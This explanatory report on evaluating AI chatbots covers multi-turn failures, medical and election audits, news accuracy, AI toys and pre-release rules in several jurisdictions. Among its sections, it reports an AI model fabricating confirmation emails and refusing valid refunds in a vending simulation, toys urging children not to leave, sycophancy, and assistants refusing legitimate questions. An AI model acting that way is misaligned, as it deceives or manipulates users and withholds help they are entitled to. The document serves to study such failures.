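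A company can use its system prompt to try to make up for missing details, but it has to test the result in the finished product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model was never right without a system prompt, but it was right 85% of the time when instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering.

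*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Sonnet 4.6, found that the instruction worked in all 100 tries when it stood alone. When it was placed inside two longer system prompts like those in real products, it worked in 0 of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other. These are small experiments on a single question, but Anthropic saw a similar problem when adding one line to a system prompt made Claude Code worse.

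An instruction can also appear to work better than it does. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised its score by 9 points on 500 questions that Li and colleagues had written earlier. On their carefully matched pairs, the same instruction did not help the model notice hidden requirements, and the model acted on absent requirements 5 points more often.

A good test of wording would collect several versions of each request from real users, keep their typing errors and omissions, and run every version through the complete product. The company should report the average score and how many requests succeeded in every version.

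### Requests spread over several messages

Many people start with a vague request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with giving all the information at once. They split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and an AI model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message.

One of their examples is a maths problem about a boy who wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. That leaves a gain of 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long until the boy is ready, and mentions the melting only in the last message. A model that answers before that message may say three hours and will have to correct itself.

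The experiment ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. Average performance fell from 90% with complete instructions to 65% with instructions split across messages, and it dropped even in conversations of only two messages. Laban and colleagues also report an average relative loss of 39%. This is larger than the drop of about 28% between the two averages, probably because lower scores fell by a larger percentage.

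Most of the loss came from inconsistency. When the researchers repeated a conversation, the models' best attempts were only somewhat worse than when they had complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much larger. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of what the next user will get. The models tended to answer too early, guess at missing details, and then rely on their own wrong answers even after the user had supplied the facts.

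Newer models still have this weakness, but it is smaller. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports that five models all did worse with split instructions on the same kind of test. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B, the largest drop of the five. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a company can't use single-message scores to choose the model that will do best in conversations.

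They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the failures. They replaced all of its replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Removing the old replies improved results on tasks that required function calls and worsened them on code. The average score rose by only 0.027, so removing earlier replies recovers little of the loss overall.

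This result is also relevant to OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which the new model's early mistakes cannot mislead it later. Simulating several turns did not help Williams and colleagues predict misbehaviour such as deception, but it might help predict wrong answers.

Giving the model a search tool does not solve the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), search improved the answers, but every search method still did worse when the question arrived in pieces than when it arrived complete. The method that did best with complete questions had the largest drop in performance.

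Companies can test for this weakness by splitting their existing test requests into several messages and repeating each conversation several times. They should look at the worst attempts as well as the average.

### The chatbot in a user's hands

Users may not benefit from a model even when it can answer their questions correctly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten descriptions, written by doctors, of medical problems that could arise at home. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

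The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the descriptions directly to the three models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and significantly worse at naming conditions.

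In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out important information. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

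Some of the fault lay with the models. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison may make the models look somewhat better than they were. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to be right. But this can't explain why the participants with chatbots did worse than the control group.

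#### Exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues also checked whether common tests would have predicted the problem. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model succeeded with the matching scenario.

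They then replaced the participants with AI models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results were much less varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

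This is also a reason to be careful with the simulated users in Laban's experiment. They can show whether a model copes with information that arrives in pieces, but they can't show which pieces a worried parent would forget to mention.

The participants used the chatbots in autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model would probably contradict itself less and might ask better questions about symptoms. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher scores would lead to better results for users, so we can't use their figures to estimate the gap in 2026. Outside researchers have since tested released health products, but a company can also run this kind of experiment itself before launch.

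A pre-release experiment would give realistic tasks to people who have never seen the product and score their decisions. It would also need a control group that uses the previous version or an ordinary search engine. Participants in the UK study received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total. The doctors' time and the analysis would cost more, but the expense would still be small for a company that plans to give medical advice to millions of people.

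### Why these results are not failure rates

None of these experiments measured how often a failure happens in real use. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests built on plans that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided failure in 54.8% of cases. But the researchers kept only requests that made a strong model fail, and they state that the set does not show how common such failures are in everyday use.

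The experiment doesn't measure how often real requests contain such a trap, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures the trap causes in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot fails half of all requests that contain one. If one real request in 50,000 does, the trap causes one failure per 100,000 requests. If one in 500 does, it causes one per 1,000.

Laboratory tasks can also make failures look rarer than they are. The simulated users in Laban's experiment eventually provided every necessary fact and seldom changed the subject, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations of this kind to go worse. But most of the conversations Potts and Sudhof studied had only one user message, so the loss from splitting a request does not apply to them.

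The tasks also differed from real use in ways that could affect the results. In the car wash experiments, models had to choose between two options, whereas a real chatbot can explain its reasoning or ask a question. Bean's participants read about symptoms they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and leave out more.

A company has to know how common a condition is in a representative sample of its own requests before it can turn a laboratory result into a failure rate. Split instructions are simple to count, because the company can read some of its longer conversations and see how often users add necessary details later. Hidden requirements are much harder to count, because the person or program reading the requests has to notice them. In the car wash question, 28.5% of the people who answered failed to notice that the car had to be there.

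## Outside audits of products already released

Outsiders can test a company's released products by asking their own questions and checking the answers, though they can't sample the requests real users make. Newspapers, nonprofits, broadcasters and doctors have recently done this with search summaries, chatbots and talking toys. The failure rates they found range from zero to more than half, partly because they chose different questions and counted different things as errors.

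### AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions

When Google defended the 2024 launch of AI Overviews, it gave no figure for their accuracy. The New York Times later asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to measure it. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi tested 4,326 searches in two rounds. It found that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

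The links became less useful for checking answers over the same period. The linked sources did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February.

Oumi automated the whole test. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and copied the passages it linked to. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own claim-checking model, HallOumi++, to compare every claim in the overview with the linked passages. Only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported.

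The accuracy score covers only the answer to the question, whereas the support score covers everything in the overview. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the correct age at which Dick Drago, a former baseball player, died, but the wrong date of death. This overview would count as correct if the question asked only for his age at death. The share of overviews with no false statements is therefore probably below 91%.

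An unsupported claim may still be true, and the source may support it elsewhere on the page. Oumi did not know exactly what text Google gives Gemini, so it assumed Gemini receives the linked passages with their page titles and addresses. It left out overviews whose links it could not trace to a passage. People checked the automatic judges on only a small sample, which included 25 accurate overviews. The rise in unsupported answers is more convincing than either percentage because Oumi used the same method in both rounds, although a change in how Google selects the linked passages could also have contributed.

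Some of the errors were simple misreadings. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. It also found the right tourism page for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river.

#### Why the error rate does not apply to all searches

Google said the test had "serious holes". The questions came from SimpleQA, a public set that OpenAI built to test models without internet access. Google objected that some of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions.

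Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3%. This suggests that wrong official answers explain only part of the result, though even three percentage points would be a third of the 9% error rate. The reply doesn't address the objection about what people search for.

That objection is sound. The Decoder explains that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test. Suppose 800 of 1,000 factual questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and Google gets 18 of the other 200 wrong. Its error rate is 1.8% on all 1,000 questions but 9% on the 200 that would qualify for the test.

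Search Engine Land nevertheless applies the error rate to all of Google's searches, more than 5 trillion a year, and concludes that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The arithmetic is correct, since 9% of about 570 million searches an hour is about 51 million, but the estimate assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If a quarter of searches produced an overview and 2% of those overviews were wrong, there would still be about 3 million wrong answers an hour.

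The true rate could also be higher than 9% for some searches, such as those about rules that changed last week. SimpleQA can't resolve this because it doesn't measure how common each kind of search is. The test also did not compare overviews with ordinary search results, so it does not show whether overviews leave people better or worse informed.

The support figures are also easy to misread. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of voting questions, describes the 37% and 56% figures as error rates, but they are the percentages of correct answers.

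### Questions about how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on questions that voters ask. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. It put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). These questions are closer to real use than those in SimpleQA, though people may phrase things differently when they talk to a chatbot than when they search.

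In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics got a fact wrong or gave outdated information. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

#### Plain questions and leading questions

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, compared six models' answers to two kinds of question about voting, asked in English and Spanish. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 plain questions after consulting current and former election officials. They also wrote five leading questions per state, built on false or misleading claims, for example about noncitizens voting.

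Twenty-nine percent of the English answers to plain questions were inaccurate, outdated or incomplete. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, while four of the six models scored between 61% and 66%. But all six models usually rejected the false claims in the leading questions, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time.

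This fits the complaint by Bullwinkel and colleagues that safety work concentrates on hostile users. But the grading exaggerates the contrast, because a model could pass a leading question just by rejecting the false claim, while a plain question also required it to mention every step that could make someone lose their vote if left out.

In Spanish, 55% of the models' answers to plain questions were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. In Gardner's test, 32% of the Spanish answers about voting were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company that tests only in English would miss these failures.

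Voters may get different answers from those the researchers saw. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which let other programs send requests directly to a model. They warn that these interfaces may lack the consumer apps' system prompts, filters and election safeguards. For example, States United notes that Claude shows a banner directing people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. A test that collects only the model's text would miss the banner, although the banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer. To measure how much the interface matters, a tester could send the same questions through the app and the developer interface on the same day and publish both error rates.

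#### From 0% to 36%

Other tests of election questions produced very different error rates. States United found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in 402 responses in January and February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

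Definitions explain some of the difference. States United counted an answer as inaccurate only if it contained a checkable false statement, so it did not count omissions, although ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. If de la Fuente and colleagues had also ignored omissions, their failure rate would have been 12%, not 29%. That is close to Gardner's 13.9%, although the questions and products differed.

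States United's perfect result is partly due to a change Google made around February 2, 2026, when it began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. All 79 responses from one of the test accounts, and many from the other, consisted of nine words and some links. Such a response can't give a wrong deadline because it doesn't give one at all. The researchers had also changed the questions and the number of states between rounds, so they could not reliably measure the improvement.

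Forum AI instead asked about news, including politics and foreign affairs, where the facts change faster than the rules for postal voting do.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a harder and quite realistic test, in which The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. ChatGPT added a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for outside partners to supply trusted election information, but serious errors still occurred. A company therefore has to check the finished guide as well as the data that goes into it.

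### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading links, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The 45% figure is therefore not the share of answers that were false, since at least a quarter of all answers had a significant problem without being badly inaccurate.

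The rate of significant problems also varied widely between products. Gemini had them in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants answered similar numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have some reason to judge the assistants harshly. They are also well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents their reporting. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists faults that a simple fact check would miss, including refusals to answer legitimate questions and an overconfident tone.

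The study appeared in October 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models behind these products. The EBU and BBC had already seen some improvement since an earlier BBC test. Forum AI's results from May 2026 show that recent events were still difficult. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found error rates of 26% on lasting topics and 44% on breaking news.

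### ChatGPT Health and urgent cases

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives consumers health advice. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* on February 23. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the product's first independent safety evaluation.

Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three doctors then decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies (TechBriefly, 2026). The researchers presented every case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to insurance, and collected 960 responses.

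ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized well-known emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, according to Medical Brief. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it recommended overly urgent care in 65% of the non-urgent cases and did well on cases of intermediate urgency.

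A chatbot could produce much of this pattern by telling everyone to see a doctor in the next day or two. That advice would sound cautious and suit the middle cases, but it would be wrong for the mildest and the most urgent ones. A company needs a separate score for emergencies because the chatbot's average score might look acceptable even though it sent no one to hospital.

The advice also became much less urgent when a case included a remark playing down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect. If a chatbot recommended less urgent care 10% of the time without such a remark, that odds ratio would raise the figure to about 57%. Many people describe their own chest pain as "probably nothing", so ordinary users would encounter this fault. Race and gender had no significant effect.

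The 52% is not a precise estimate for all emergencies. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, and if the four levels of urgency had equal numbers of cases, just 15 were emergencies. The researchers chose the cases as a stress test, not as a sample of what people ask. Clinicians also wrote the descriptions, whereas people in the laboratory work on medical advice often left out important symptoms.

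### Talking toys

Consumer groups have tested AI toys less formally. For the U.S. PIRG Education Fund's report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) chose four toys. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, they could fully test only three because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet long enough.

One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. When testers said they had to go, two toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. FlowingData (2025) quotes the group as saying that the toys' safeguards "can break down entirely". *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that a teddy bear called Kumma, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gave instructions for lighting a match.

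A tester who asks a teddy bear about sex is deliberately trying to make it fail, but a child may innocently raise the subject by repeating a word from the playground. Children also say goodbye to their toys all the time, so a toy that responds by urging them to stay fails in everyday use.

Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (January 2026) rated the risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after a test of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It objected in part to design features that create emotional attachment, so a toy can fail this review even if every fact it gives a child is correct.

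Neither group set out to estimate a failure rate, and three toys are too few to judge the whole market. The tests still show why a toy maker can't rely on its model supplier's testing. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not for children, so its tests of ChatGPT are a poor guide to how a teddy bear will talk to a six-year-old.

### How the audits differ

The choice of questions, graders and definitions affects every result. The table leaves out the tests by Forum AI and The Washington Post.

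| Audit | Source of the questions | Who or what graded the answers | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | AI models, with a small check by hand | A wrong answer; separately, any claim that the linked passages did not support |
| Gardner | Google autocomplete | The firm Dewey Digital ran the analysis | A stated fact that was wrong or outdated |
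| de la Fuente and colleagues, plain questions | Written by researchers with advice from election officials | Seven analysts, after an AI model's first pass | A wrong or outdated answer, or an omission that could harm the voter |
| States United | Standard questions about registration, dates, voting and candidates | Researchers, against official state websites | A checkable false statement; omissions counted separately |
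| EBU and BBC | Questions about news and current affairs | Journalists | A significant problem, including poor sourcing |
| Mount Sinai | 60 cases written by clinicians | Comparison with the urgency set by three doctors | Advice that was too urgent or not urgent enough |
| Murray and colleagues | Conversations with toys | The testers | Unsuitable content or behaviour, weak privacy or poor parental controls |

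Automatic grading made it possible to check thousands of overviews, but it works best when each question has one short answer. The journalists and doctors could judge more complicated answers, but their standards are harder to apply consistently, since two journalists may disagree about whether a missing detail is a "significant" problem. To address this, De la Fuente and colleagues had analysts independently grade 300 responses again and compare the results.

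None of these audits used a random sample of users' questions. Even Gardner's autocomplete questions were a selection of popular ones. The results are most useful for comparing products or versions on the same questions, and for finding faults that a company should fix.

### Which failures a developer could have found first

Developers could have found most of these failures before launch by running the same tests. The clearest example is the medical test, which needed 60 cases, three doctors to judge them and 960 responses. Its results appeared within eight weeks of the product's launch. OpenAI could have run a similar test beforehand and made missed emergencies a reason to block the launch.

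Toy makers could have found the problem with goodbyes by playing with the toys for an afternoon. Finding the sexual conversations might have required longer sessions and a tester willing to raise awkward subjects. PIRG has asked companies to let outside researchers test toys before they go on sale, which would help small firms that have no such testers.

Google could have run the SimpleQA questions through AI Overviews before it switched to Gemini 3. It would also have done the support test better than Oumi, because it knows exactly what text its model receives. If Google compared the two versions only on accuracy, the new version would have looked like a clear improvement.

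Voting questions are predictable too, and official websites provide the answers. In the June test, 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers relied on information from past elections, which a check against current rules would have revealed. But states change their rules, and courts can overturn them weeks before a vote. An answer that was correct at launch can therefore become wrong, so a company would have to repeat the test throughout the campaign.

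A company can't write test questions about next month's news, but it can measure how its product handles this week's news and use the result to decide how to treat breaking stories in general. If the error rate is too high, the product can show links instead of a written answer, as Google did with some election queries. Users lose the explanation, so this is better suited to questions where a wrong answer would do real harm.

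### What an audit leaves open

An audit can show that a released product fails, but not whether the company tested for that failure. OpenAI may never have tested ChatGPT Health on less obvious emergencies, may have seen the problem and launched anyway, or may have changed the product after testing it. The 52% is consistent with all three. Outsiders would need internal records, like the leaked review of The Washington Post's podcasts, to know which happened.

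Products also change after an audit, and sometimes during it, as States United found with Google's links. According to NPR, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers since the October test. Such a claim is hard to check by repeating a few of the old questions. Google can give different overviews for identical searches made seconds apart, so one correct answer does not prove that a fault has been fixed. A company may also have fixed only the examples that made the news.

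De la Fuente and colleagues published all their questions in both languages, so anyone can use them to test current models. The original study asked each question once. A fair repeat would ask each one several times and add new questions on the same subjects, in case a developer has fixed only the answers to the published ones.

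## What laws and standards require before release

None of the main rules in China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union sets a maximum error rate for a general chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. China comes closest, with a standard that limits how often a chatbot may refuse harmless questions. The US and Singapore offer voluntary guidance on testing everyday quality, and the EU relies mainly on liability after someone is harmed. The binding duties before release mostly concern prohibited content and severe risks, such as help with weapons.

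### China's question banks

Under China's Interim Measures of 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has to assess the service's safety and file it with the authorities. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, explained how to do the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, and keeps the main pass rates.

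Both documents list the same 31 risks, which include inciting subversion of the state, discriminating by region or age, infringing copyright and endangering someone's health. The company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks that concern prohibited content or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the other 14.

The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the model's answers. It also checks answers with software, such as a keyword search. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

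Because the standard allows a 10% failure rate, a company that tests 1,000 questions can pass with 100 bad answers. Even with no bad answers, the true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. The standard also counts every failure equally, so advice that could kill someone counts the same as an insult about the user's home province. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on age discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail every sampled question on three risks of that size and still pass, since that would add up to about 75 failures.

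This does not mean that one user in ten will get a bad answer, because the company writes the questions around the listed risks rather than sampling them from real use.

#### Accuracy without a pass rate

Two of the 31 risks do concern everyday quality: answers that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge and answers that can't help the user. But they apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling, and the question bank needs only 20 questions on each. Those 40 questions would make up 2% of a 2,000-question bank, so a medical chatbot could get all of them wrong and still score 98%.

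For other services, the company must take technical measures to reduce errors and make answers more helpful. The assessor checks the technical documents for these measures. A company could apparently meet this requirement by connecting its chatbot to a search engine, even if the answers didn't improve.

The test also measures what the model produces before filters or other software process it. A test like this would probably have missed the changes that made Claude Code worse.

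#### Harmless questions

The test for needless refusals is the part of the standard closest to ordinary use. The company writes at least 500 questions that its chatbot should answer, on subjects including Chinese history, geography, customs, ethnicity, gender and health. It tests the chatbot on at least 300 of them, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5%. A second bank contains questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those.

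The two tests work well together, because a chatbot that refused everything would do well on most safety questions but fail on the harmless ones. The choice of subjects is also sensible, because a company worried about the censors might block any question that mentions an ethnic group, even one about which languages people speak in Yunnan.

The refusal test checks only whether the chatbot answers. If someone asks how long the Grand Canal is and the chatbot gives half the true length, it still passes.

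#### How binding the standard is

*GB/T 45654-2025*, a catalogue entry from a seller of translated standards, lists the 2025 standard as a "recommended" national standard. In practice, a company would still find it hard to ignore, because the assessment itself is a legal duty and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, describes the 2024 document as a clear standard for carrying it out.

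The rules also differ in how binding they are. The 2025 standard requires the 90% pass rate in its main text. The 5% limit on refusals now appears only in an appendix marked "for reference", although the main text still requires services to answer questions that are neither extreme nor designed to draw out illegal content.

Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself if the people responsible signed the report. It could also report that it had failed a requirement and explain how it planned to meet the requirement. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards while they race to develop new models.

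Companies must also repeat the assessment after "important" model updates. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have counted as important, but sycophancy is not one of the 31 risks. A sycophantic answer would have failed only if it also posed a listed risk, such as endangering someone's mental health, and the update could have passed with 100 such failures.

### American advice on everyday quality

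The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pays more attention to everyday failures, but its guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 Generative AI Profile lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination. The profile warns that tests before release may not match the conditions in which people use a product, and that a good score on an exam written for humans does not guarantee reliable answers.

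NIST's suggestions would have helped in several of the cases above. It advises companies to check the sources and citations in a system's answers before release, a test Oumi later ran on Google's AI Overviews. It also suggests setting minimum performance thresholds as part of the decision to launch, which The Washington Post did not do for its podcasts. But NIST lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could follow the advice and still set them very low.

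NIST's ARIA programme, which began in 2024, tries out evaluations that add red teaming and field testing to model testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. In field testing, people use the application as they would in ordinary life.

One task in the ARIA pilot was to discuss television series without giving away the plot. An application that refused to discuss any series would do well in red teaming because it would never reveal an ending, but field testers would quickly find it useless. ARIA therefore tests ordinary requests directly, which few official programmes do, but participation is voluntary and a poor result does not prevent a launch.

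### Government access before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI models. According to Roll Call (2026), it asks federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework that lets developers submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities determines whether the framework covers it. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

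The government finalized the framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test models' hacking capabilities. Separate voluntary agreements let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. These also focus on national security, including biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

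Outsiders can't check the framework's exact terms. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If companies feel unable to decline, a voluntary review can work much like a compulsory one. But nothing in the order suggests that reviewers check for everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

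#### The limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google, for example, released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On September 30, 2026, it gave the model to vetted cybersecurity defenders while it continued to strengthen safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that more than 650 organizations belonged to the programme and that thousands of Google employees were already using the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13, only 13 days later.

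The first stage of this staged rollout could reveal little about everyday failures. Security specialists ask about vulnerable code, and few will use the model to plan a child's birthday party. They and Google's staff also had a version without the cyber guardrails, so if those guardrails made the consumer version refuse a harmless question about a forgotten Wi-Fi password, they would not have seen it.

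*Google Is Already Having Problems With Its Latest AI Model* (Wright, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees thought the company's Argon model struggled with certain real-world tasks, including coding, despite its excellent benchmark results. Google said the claims were inaccurate. In a test by the safety testing company Andon Labs, Argon ran a simulated vending machine business and was scored on its final bank balance. It fabricated confirmation emails and refused refunds to customers who had received defective goods.

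The vending machine result comes from a game that rewards profit, so it is weak evidence about how Argon treats real customers. It is still a good reason to test, before launch, how a customer service product based on Argon handles refund requests. Under current US rules, whether the company runs that test depends on its own commitments.

### Singapore's guidance for applications

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation have written a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It is voluntary, like NIST's profile, but more practical. The 2025 draft covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Hallucination is an everyday failure, and undesirable content and disclosure of private data can be too.

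The guidance concerns the finished application, where many everyday failures arise. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model to answer questions about the bank's fees. The model's developer can't know this year's fee for a lost card, so even a thorough test of the model would not show whether the chatbot gets it right. The bank can write questions from its own fee schedule and check the chatbot's answers against it.

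The guidance draws on a pilot in which Singapore paired specialist testers with 17 organizations that used generative AI. One lesson was that ready-made test data rarely suited the application, so the organizations had to create their own. Another was to test the parts of an application as well as its final answers. If the bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee, the bank needs to know whether the search tool found an old document or the model misread a current one.

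### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for a general consumer chatbot are fairly light and don't include testing it on ordinary requests. The company must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and avoid a short list of banned practices. The developer of the underlying model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data.

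The Act requires more from developers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, conduct adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find. The EU's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The list doesn't cover everyday errors, such as a chatbot inventing train times.

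The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate. Their developers must test them before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer gives it. A program sold for diagnosing patients would usually qualify as a medical device and face strict rules, while a general chatbot usually would not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

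### Liability for defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

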